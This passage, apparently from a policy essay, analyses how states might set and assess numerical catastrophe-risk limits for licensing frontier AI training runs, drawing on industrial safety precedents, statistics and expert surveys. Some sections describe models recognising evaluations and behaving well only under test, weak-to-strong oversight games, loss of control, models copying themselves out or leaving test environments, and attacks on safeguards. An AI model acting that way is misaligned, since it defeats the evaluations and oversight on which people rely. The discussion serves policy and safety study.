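A plant with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 50 people would be four times safer than the British guide requires, but its risk would be 125 times the Dutch limit. A British operator would still have to consider whether it could reduce the risk further. The expected deaths are 50/20,000, or 0.0025 a year, and 0.075 over a thirty-year life. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would therefore be justified at a cost of up to about £1.2 million (0.075 × £1.65 million × 10). The British limit can be looser because operators are expected to get well below it, while the Dutch figure is roughly the level planners want them to reach.

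Practice did not fully match this explanation. The same guidance told inspectors not to enforce reductions where the risk was purely societal, so the duty to reduce the risk of rare disasters further was partly voluntary. Officials later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the guide of 1 in 5,000. Ale's comparison therefore explains the individual limits better than it explains the 500-fold gap.

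Cost also influenced the limits. After a flood killed 1,835 people in the Netherlands in 1953, a commission based the height of the dykes on a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of flooding. Ale and colleagues cite several authors who suggest that the commission simply found 1 in 10,000 a nice number. The commission considered the cost, about 0.5 percent of national income a year, reasonable.

After gas extraction began to cause earthquakes in the province of Groningen, the government eventually had to choose a limit there too. The industrial limit of 1 in a million would have meant demolishing existing houses and building new ones. The government used the flood limit of 1 in 100,000 instead.

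AI has no equivalent of Canvey Island, an existing hazard that ministers judged just tolerable, so negotiators would have to choose a figure without that benchmark. They would also have to specify whether developers must reduce risk below the limit. If a treaty set only a limit of 1 in 10,000, British lawyers might assume that developers below it must keep reducing risk, while a developer used to fixed limits would stop there. The two sides could therefore agree to the same limit but expect different levels of protection.

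### France and China

France relies less on exact frequencies. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency, in *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009), called the French approach a hybrid, close to a full numerical analysis but with some qualitative elements. Under a ministerial order of September 2005, operators place each possible accident in one of five probability classes and one of five severity classes. Officials use a grid of the two to decide whether to accept the plant, ask for more safeguards or refuse it. Operators may choose the probability class from a verbal description. The lowest class is for events that are not impossible on current knowledge but are not known to have occurred anywhere in the world over a very large number of installation-years.

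Such a scale could suit an agency that distrusts precise estimates for AI. The wording of its lowest class is a useful safeguard, because an accident qualifies only if it has never happened and the industry has run long enough for that record to be good evidence that the accident is unlikely. The frontier AI industry has not run that long. However, two applications in the same broad class can differ tenfold in risk, and an applicant near a boundary has a strong reason to argue for the lower class.

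China's national standard GB 36894, in force since March 2019, sets numerical risk limits for plants that make or store hazardous chemicals. A new plant may expose places such as schools and hospitals to an individual risk of no more than 3 in 10 million a year, which is stricter than the Dutch limit. The limit for an existing plant is 3 in a million a year. For societal risk, the standard has three bands, like Britain's, and operators in the middle band must reduce the risk as far as they can. China therefore combines a strict limit with a duty to reduce risk further, so negotiators don't have to choose between the two.

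The gap between new and existing plants has a parallel in Britain, where HSE reasoned that refusing planning permission for houses near a chemical plant costs little compared with fixing the same risk once people live there. An AI agency would face a similar problem with models released before the treaty, because it could refuse a new training run but could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

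### Per run, per model, per year or per developer

A risk limit such as 1 in 10,000 is incomplete without a unit. American aviation guidance from 1988 sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Because the limit applies to each hour of flying, the total risk allowed grows with traffic. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, the limit would permit one such failure every twenty years on average, and if they flew 100 million hours, it would permit one every ten. This makes sense for passengers, since the risk of a given flight stays the same and only people who fly take it.

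For chemical sites, HSE assesses risk for each "single major industrial activity", which can mean all the units that one company controls on one site, or a whole pipeline. Dutch officials calculate individual risk for each activity separately, except at the largest sites, where they add up all the company's installations. For transport, the Dutch guide value applies to each kilometre of the route. A 100-kilometre route that just met it along its whole length would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills at least 100 people, which is 1,000 times the guide value for a chemical site.

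The unit a risk limit applies to, such as a single plant or training run, matters less for chemicals than it would for AI, because a leak in Rotterdam doesn't endanger people on Canvey Island. A catastrophe from any frontier training run could reach everyone, so everyone bears the combined risk of all the runs.

Suppose ten developers each train four frontier models a year and release five versions of each. The agency sets a limit of 1 in 10,000, every application is exactly at the limit, and the risks are independent. If *L* is the limit and *n* is the number of units in a period, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is 1 − (1 − *L*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

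| The limit applies to | Units a year | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world, per year | 1 | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Each developer, per year | 10 | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| Each training run | 40 | 0.4 percent | 4 percent |
| Each released version | 200 | 2 percent | 18 percent |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about 200 times more risk in the last row than in the first, so two states could agree on that number and still be as far apart as the British and the Dutch.

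Each unit also leaves gaps. If the limit applies to each training run, a company can divide a large project into several runs, each with its own allowance, and the agency would have to decide when further training of an old model counts as a new run. A limit on each released version would miss thefts and accidents inside the company, and it would treat a version with a thousand users like one with a billion. Under a limit for each developer, a company could set up subsidiaries to gain more allowances, and every new developer would raise the total risk allowed. A yearly limit needs a rule for risks that last, because thieves who copy a model's weights can misuse them long after the year the developer trained it.

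A single yearly limit for the whole world is the only one of the four that caps the total, but members would have to divide the allowance among themselves. With 40 runs a year, each could have a risk of only 1 in 400,000, and a 41st applicant would have to wait or take some of another's share. States that host many developers would prefer a limit per run, because each new project would bring its own allowance. States with no frontier developers, which bear the risk but get less of the profit, would want the global cap. As a compromise, members could license each run against its own limit, review the total every year, and tighten the limit when the number of applications rises, though applicants would then not know the limit more than a year ahead.

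### Thresholds proposed for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the EU announced there that they intended to define such thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, offered guidance for that work in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advise developers to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, to compare each model with a suitable baseline to distinguish a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one, and to follow the affirmative safety approach. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, because waiting for better data could mean acting only after harm has occurred.

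Raman and colleagues offer no standard scale of severity or definitive estimates of likelihood. They also define intolerable risk far more widely than industrial regulators do, including discrimination, economic disruption and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A change in values can't be plotted on an FN-curve, and China and the United States would also disagree about which changes are unwelcome, so an international limit would probably have to start with deaths and leave the other harms to national law. In January 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit group, also called for concrete thresholds to supplement the companies' promises. More than a year later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found unresolved problems at every stage of managing frontier AI risk, including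 deciding how much to accept.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it is defined directly by what society wants to avoid. It could also stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the results. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company or regulator would first set a limit on risk, use it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

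Regulators could derive a capability threshold from a risk limit by estimating how many groups will attempt an attack and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, and analysts expect 10 groups a year to attempt one. An attack has three difficult steps, and an unaided novice group succeeds at each step 1 percent of the time, independently. If *s* is the success rate at each step, the yearly chance is about 10 × *s*³. Without AI it is 1 in 100,000, and it reaches the limit when *s* is about 2 percent. The capability threshold would then be a model that roughly doubles a novice group's success rate at each step, which testers can look for. But if analysts expect 100 groups to try, the chance is already at the limit without help from any model. The threshold therefore depends on a guess about how many groups will attempt an attack,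 even though the test looks objective.

That uncertainty is a good reason for Koessler and colleagues' caution, but their advice is harder for an international agency to follow than for a company. A company can weigh a threshold alongside other considerations and answer for the result. If an agency's reviewers did the same, they might refuse an applicant who met the limit, and governments would suspect political motives. Ale and colleagues make a similar complaint about the British system, where they say everything is negotiable and the outcome is unpredictable. They add that the system depends on a powerful and well-informed regulator. Fixed limits also have a weakness, because companies may let their risk rise to whatever the law allows.

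Britain found a partial answer in the 1980s, when an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked HSE to explain to the public how it judged risks and why people should tolerate them. HSE published its upper and lower limits and used its judgement for risks between them. A treaty could likewise require the agency to refuse applications above an upper limit, approve those below a lower one, and leave the rest to reviewers' judgement. Members would have to agree on two numbers rather than one, but each could be further from the contested cases. A government that wanted a single strict limit could accept a looser upper one if applicants below it still had to reduce their risk.

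## Agreeing on a probability of AI catastrophe that cannot be measured

Once states had agreed on a limit such as 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to decide whether the risk from a proposed training run was below it. Safety regulators usually estimate a probability by counting past accidents, combining the failure rates of parts or testing the product many times. These methods are of little use for a catastrophe that no AI system has yet caused.

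### Why the usual sources of a probability fail

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year. Frontier AI has a short record with no catastrophes. Six years have passed since OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. Even if the chance of catastrophe had been 39 percent in each of those years, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of no catastrophe in all six.

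When engineers have no accidents to count, they can estimate a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts. Analysts of a nuclear power station know how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail, so they can estimate how often all the reactor's cooling systems would fail at once. The weights of an AI model have no individual failure rates, and researchers only partly understand how they work together. The relevant knowledge is also split between organisations. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious groups and society's weak points.

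Frontier models also change faster than evidence about them can accumulate. Crash-testing one car provides evidence about every other car of that design, but testing a model provides evidence about one set of weights, and the next training run will produce a different set, perhaps with new abilities. Even an old model can surprise people once users connect it to new tools. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the pace of change.

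Unlike a car in a crash test, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of the time could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would look safe in those tests.

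### What a clean run of tests can show

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When the system passes every trial, the upper bound on *p* at 95 percent confidence is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million such trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then take about 4.7 million trials.

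A developer may need far more trials than that. Suppose a model receives a million requests a year that could each lead to a catastrophe if it complied, and the limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The model may then comply with at most 1 in 10 billion of these requests, and showing that it meets this limit would take 30 billion trials in which it never complies.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Testers who run 3,000 scenarios a thousand times each collect three million answers but try only 3,000 situations. If the danger lies in an unusual situation, their bound is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a million.

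Real attackers also have more time than testers do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes testers with a good incentive to succeed who spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards. They extracted some harmful answers, but no tester did so on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. These results are compatible because, if each hour counts as a trial, 3,000 hours without a complete failure show only that such failures happen less than about once per thousand hours, and a public challenge can easily attract thousands of hours of effort.

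More trials don't help if the model can recognise them. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that a model behaves well only under test. Another million clean trials of the same kind would leave their estimate at 5 percent, because such a model would pass them just as one that always behaves well would. To change that estimate, testers would have to make their scenarios indistinguishable from real use or find evidence inside the model. Watching the model in real use would also help, but only after the agency had licensed its training.

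### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

An applicant who claims a risk of one in a billion has to rely on an argument, since nobody can run enough tests. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The probability that reviewers need is

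P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is wrong is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if it is wrong is 1 percent. The possibility of a wrong argument adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which makes the total about ten thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the total. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance that the argument is wrong and the risk if it is, which gives a total just over one in a million.

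A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is fairly generous to the applicant. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They separate three places where an argument can fail:

- **Theory:** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His physics did not include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered.
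- **Model:** American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory but left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Particle colliders are a closer precedent, because some people feared that they could destroy the Earth. One analysis of a collider at Brookhaven in New York put the risk from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the calculated risk.

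The Brookhaven analysis relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for billions of years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected the analysis and found an even smaller risk, but the collider had already been running for five years. For the later Large Hadron Collider, a physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than that.

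Physicists strengthened the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider by making several separate arguments. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them harmless, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. A flaw in one argument would not invalidate the others. An AI developer could likewise argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop anyone from using such an ability, and that nobody could steal the weights. But if the first two arguments rely on the same tests, a model that behaves differently when tested would invalidate both.

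Critics could object that an unknown flaw might make the true risk lower just as easily as higher. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate estimates, but reply that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any other figure is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous. But people have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities under discussion are far from tiny.

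The formula restricts how strict a numerical limit an agency can usefully set. Under a single global cap, each of 40 yearly runs would get a limit of 1 in 400,000. If reviewers assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety case is wrong and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it is, the risk from that possibility alone would be 1 in 100,000, so no applicant could meet the limit, however good its calculation. An applicant could pass only by making its safety case more reliable, for example by having independent teams repeat the work.

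### The Compton constant and the Trinity test

In 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build extremely capable AI ends with people losing control of it. He told the *Guardian* that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global rules. His own estimate was above 90 percent.

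*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tests part of the question with games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. It scores the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where someone 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. It then looks for the best way to chain overseers, so that people control one model, which controls a slightly stronger one, and so on. With a total gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debates, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a party game of deception), 10.0 percent in spotting hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent in war games. Success rates fell as the gap grew.

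To get from these games to a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, one has to assume that models will want to escape, that the gap will become large and that no other safeguard will work. The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies here, but it lowers the estimate. If there is a 50 percent chance that the argument for 90 percent is sound, and the risk is 10 percent if it isn't, the total risk is 50 percent. That is still very high, but it depends on two numbers that nobody knows how to measure.

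The name comes from Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction that would burn the atmosphere. Pearl Buck, a novelist who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

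Probably no one calculated such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that probabilities were not involved. The best-known technical report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They found that hot air would lose energy faster than the reactions could produce it. But they also thought the complexity of their argument and its weak experimental basis made more work "highly desirable".

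The Trinity physicists had equations for how hot gas loses energy, but nobody has equations for whether a model will try to escape control. Trinity is also a poor precedent for an international agency because a few scientists in one country settled the question in secret, on behalf of everyone else. If Buck's account is right, though, the physicists chose their limit before seeing the result, and states could do the same.

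### What experts and forecasters estimate

Without measurements, reviewers could ask experts for their opinions. The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists who answer repeated rounds of questions. Their answers from May and June 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

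In late 2025, 272 specialists took part in the Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The best-known older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

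| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10 percent of people die within five years because of AI, by 2100 | Median 2 percent if progress is slow, 10 percent if rapid |
| 272 specialists, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities by 2030, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5 percent |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | Median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent |

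Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how each study defines catastrophe. The Delphi study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (which a single hurricane can cause) or a collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths. Its median expert gave a probability of 1 percent for 2030 even with rapid progress, about a twentieth of the Delphi figure. The Delphi study warned that its numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

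The Delphi specialists' estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent when they assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's own website, argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is true of chemical plants, but those frameworks rarely count the collapse of privacy as a catastrophe.

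Current and former employees of AI companies often give high figures, but these are hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

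The choice of respondents changes the result as much as the wording of the question does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI catastrophe gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent before it began. The question was close to the one the 2023 researchers answered, but it added the condition that AI development was "unimpeded", and people who attend such events are more worried than most. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the original question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that wording can change experts' answers substantially, and that experts have no track record on such questions, so nobody can check whether events they consider 10 percent likely happen 10 percent of the time.

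Asking more experts would give a steadier average, but each expert would be just as unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Debate has not removed the disagreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people with opposed views discussed the question for weeks. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other, although the participants had read each other's arguments closely, so an agency could not expect its reviewers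 to agree if it gave them more time for discussion.

An agency might ask AI models instead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgements, because the models have probably absorbed published surveys during training. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations. Reviewers who relied on several AI assistants could therefore mistake repeated survey results for independent agreement.

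Surveys also estimate the risk from all AI, while reviewers must judge a single training run. LEAP's median estimate under rapid progress, 10 percent by 2100, is about 1 in 700 a year if the risk is spread evenly. Divided among 40 frontier runs a year, that is about 1 in 28,000 per run. The average run would then meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run, even though all the runs together would exceed a global limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. The risk would actually be concentrated in the most capable models, so the average is a poor guide to any particular license application.

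### Risk models that start from benchmark results

Some researchers break the question into steps that specialists know something about. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark that compares models on a standard set of hacking exercises, and asked them to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario for models with different abilities. The researchers considered this small pilot promising but in need of improvement.

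In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) extended the method by building nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models simulating experts, estimated how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then combined thousands of random draws from these estimates to produce a range of possible harm. The estimates suggested faster, more effective attacks on more targets.

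In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack twice a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success, so the yearly harm is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million. Experts think a new model would raise the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to 3, the success rate to 8 percent and the damage per success to $2.5 million. The yearly harm becomes $90 million, so four modest increases multiply the total by 4.5. Errors also multiply, so if each factor could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be 16 times higher or lower.

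The method's main advantage is that two governments can see which step they disagree about. If one thinks the model will attract new criminals and the other doesn't, they can study recent recruitment instead of arguing about how worried to be in general. Koessler and colleagues also describe a safeguard against applicants who want a low answer, in which separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack so that none of them controls the total.

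The method works best for cybercrime, where police and insurers have records of past attacks to check the estimates against. There are almost no such records for engineered pandemics and none for loss of control. Benchmark scores also stop being informative once models solve nearly every task. A licensing agency would also have to forecast the benchmark score of a model that doesn't exist yet, adding another guess to the rest. Using language models as stand-ins for experts is cheap, but Kauk's results are a reason to check their estimates against those of human experts.

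### What states might accept instead of a single number

States could agree on a range rather than a single probability. Each government would compare the same range with its own limit, and a cautious one might use the upper end while another used the middle. This would separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about acceptable risk. But the range for frontier AI is so wide that comparing it with a limit would rarely settle whether to grant a license. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent, which includes any limit a state is likely to propose.

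Members would also have to agree on how to combine opinions before seeing them. Otherwise a government could pick whichever method suited its policy, since statisticians defend both the ordinary and the geometric average. The ordinary average of the 20 percent and 0.12 percent in the adversarial collaboration is about 10 percent. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product and gives less weight to the larger figure, is about 1.5 percent.

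A standing council of experts could produce the range and explain it. Finke considers such a council for a treaty that caps the computation used in training runs, where it would advise on when to raise the cap. He expects states to resist a council that issues an overall probability of catastrophe, because a government may weigh the risks differently, for instance by giving more weight to mass unemployment than to AI escaping control. Governments may also all be more cautious than the council, or all less cautious. Either way, they would see the council's number as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign.

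The council could instead address narrower questions, which experts can answer better than they can estimate the chance of extinction. Finke suggests that states could ask it whether researchers have solved specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain outputs, or building one that withstands a fixed amount of attack. An agency could ask whether a planned run is riskier than the last one it approved, and which missing test would reduce the doubt most. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its role is to summarise research, not to judge individual models.

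Finke recommends postponing the decision. States would restrict training for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The members would then decide whether to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This avoids giving experts the final decision, but a state that dislikes the limits could refuse every proposal and wait for the treaty to lapse. A licensing treaty would be more stable if the old rules stayed in force until members agreed on new ones.

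A third substitute is a list of warning events, each with a response that states agree on in advance. Members might agree to stop every run above a certain size for 90 days if an evaluator confirmed that a model had copied itself to an outside server. The 2026 incidents in which models left their test environments are candidates for such a list. States don't need to agree on a probability to sign up, because a sceptic can accept the response while believing the event will never happen.

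Such an event would not make governments agree about the risk. If both sides accept that an event is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, it multiplies each side's odds by four. A side that started at 20 percent would move to 50 percent, and one that started at 0.12 percent would move to about 0.5 percent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative events the participants could find that might occur before 2030 was an evaluator concluding that a model could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The response has to be automatic because the two sides would still disagree about whether it was justified.

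Choosing the events is difficult. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Most forecasters expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Such an event would be easy to verify, but a power cut that killed 50 people would reveal little about whether the next model could help someone make a virus. An event closer to the feared harm, such as a model deceiving its testers, is more informative but easier to dispute.

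A period without incidents under a treaty would be weak evidence of safety because, as Finke notes, it reveals little about what would happen without the treaty's limits. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Companies have the opposite incentive and might not report an incident. Some LEAP forecasters who doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity expected smaller events to prompt protective rules first. But smaller events are more likely to come first with cyberattacks, where attackers make many attempts, than with a virus that someone releases once.

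## How sure reviewers must be, and how the bar rises with capability

Even if states agreed on a range of estimates for the risk of a training run, they would still have to decide how convincing an applicant's evidence must be. Courts use three standards of proof, and diplomats would probably try those first.

### Why courtroom standards fit forecasts poorly

American courts have a standard of proof between the civil one (more likely true than not) and the criminal one (beyond reasonable doubt). It is called clear and convincing evidence, and it applies to grave matters such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Courts rarely attach numbers to the two higher standards. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled his fellow federal judges in Brooklyn for *United States v. Fatico* (1978), they put clear and convincing evidence at 60 to 75 percent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76 to 95 percent.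 Reviewers from dozens of legal systems would presumably differ more than these judges, who sat on the same court and applied the same words.

A court decides whether something happened, such as whether a defendant robbed a bank, and a figure of 90 percent measures the jury's confidence in that fact. For a training run that has not started, there is no such fact to establish. If an applicant had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its run would not cause a disaster, and this meant 95 percent, the agency could license a run with a 5 percent chance of one. If reviewers could refuse a license only by showing that a disaster was more likely than not, they would have to license a run with a 49 percent chance.

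The standard makes more sense when applied to the claim that the risk is below a limit. But reviewers must also count the risk if that claim is wrong, as Ord and colleagues showed. If they are 95 percent confident that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, and think it would be 1 in 100 if they are wrong, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,700. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, an applicant could satisfy the strictest legal standard and still pose almost six times the permitted risk.

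### The error-cost rule

Decision theorists set the standard by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the overall chance that the run ends in disaster, including the chance that the safety case is wrong. Let *A* be the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Approving the run costs *pA* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusal is therefore cheaper when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

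*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the civil standard. The law professor John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio the English jurist William Blackstone made famous, a jury should convict when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

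Suppose one state thinks a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal (*A* = 99*R*). It should refuse a run when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. A state that thinks a false approval is 999,999 times as bad should refuse when the chance is above one in a million. If both accept that the chance is 1 in 5,000, the first state should approve the run because the risk is well below its threshold, and the second should refuse because the risk is 200 times its threshold. More evidence would settle their disagreement only if it moved the estimate above 1 percent or below one in a million.

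Two reasonable governments could hold such different ratios. Suppose both put the cost of refusing a safe run at $10 billion and value each death avoided at $10 million. A government that thinks the worst plausible accident would kill 100,000 people puts *A* at $1 trillion, 100 times *R*, and refuses when the chance of that accident reaches just under 1 percent. A government that fears a billion deaths puts *A* at $10 quadrillion, a million times *R*. They would also disagree about whether *R* should include losses such as delayed medical advances or a rival's lead. This matters because, when *R* is small compared with *A*, doubling *R* roughly doubles the risk a state should accept.

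The rule doesn't work for a government that thinks no benefit could justify any chance of human extinction. That government in effect makes *A* infinite, so its threshold is zero and it must refuse every run. The rule is also easy to manipulate if reviewers choose *A* and *R* for each application, because they can then justify either decision. Governments would have to fix the ratio between *A* and *R* in advance and leave only *p* to the reviewers.

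Unlike a jury, an agency can also order another test. Suppose *A* = 99*R* and the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent. The rule favours approval, with an expected loss of 0.005 × 99*R*, or about 0.5*R*. Suppose also that a test costing 0.1*R* would catch 70 percent of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. Testing first lowers the expected loss to 0.1*R* + 0.005 × 0.3 × 99*R*, or about 0.25*R*. Reviewers should therefore demand the test even though the application already meets the standard.

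### How confidence in a safety case is judged

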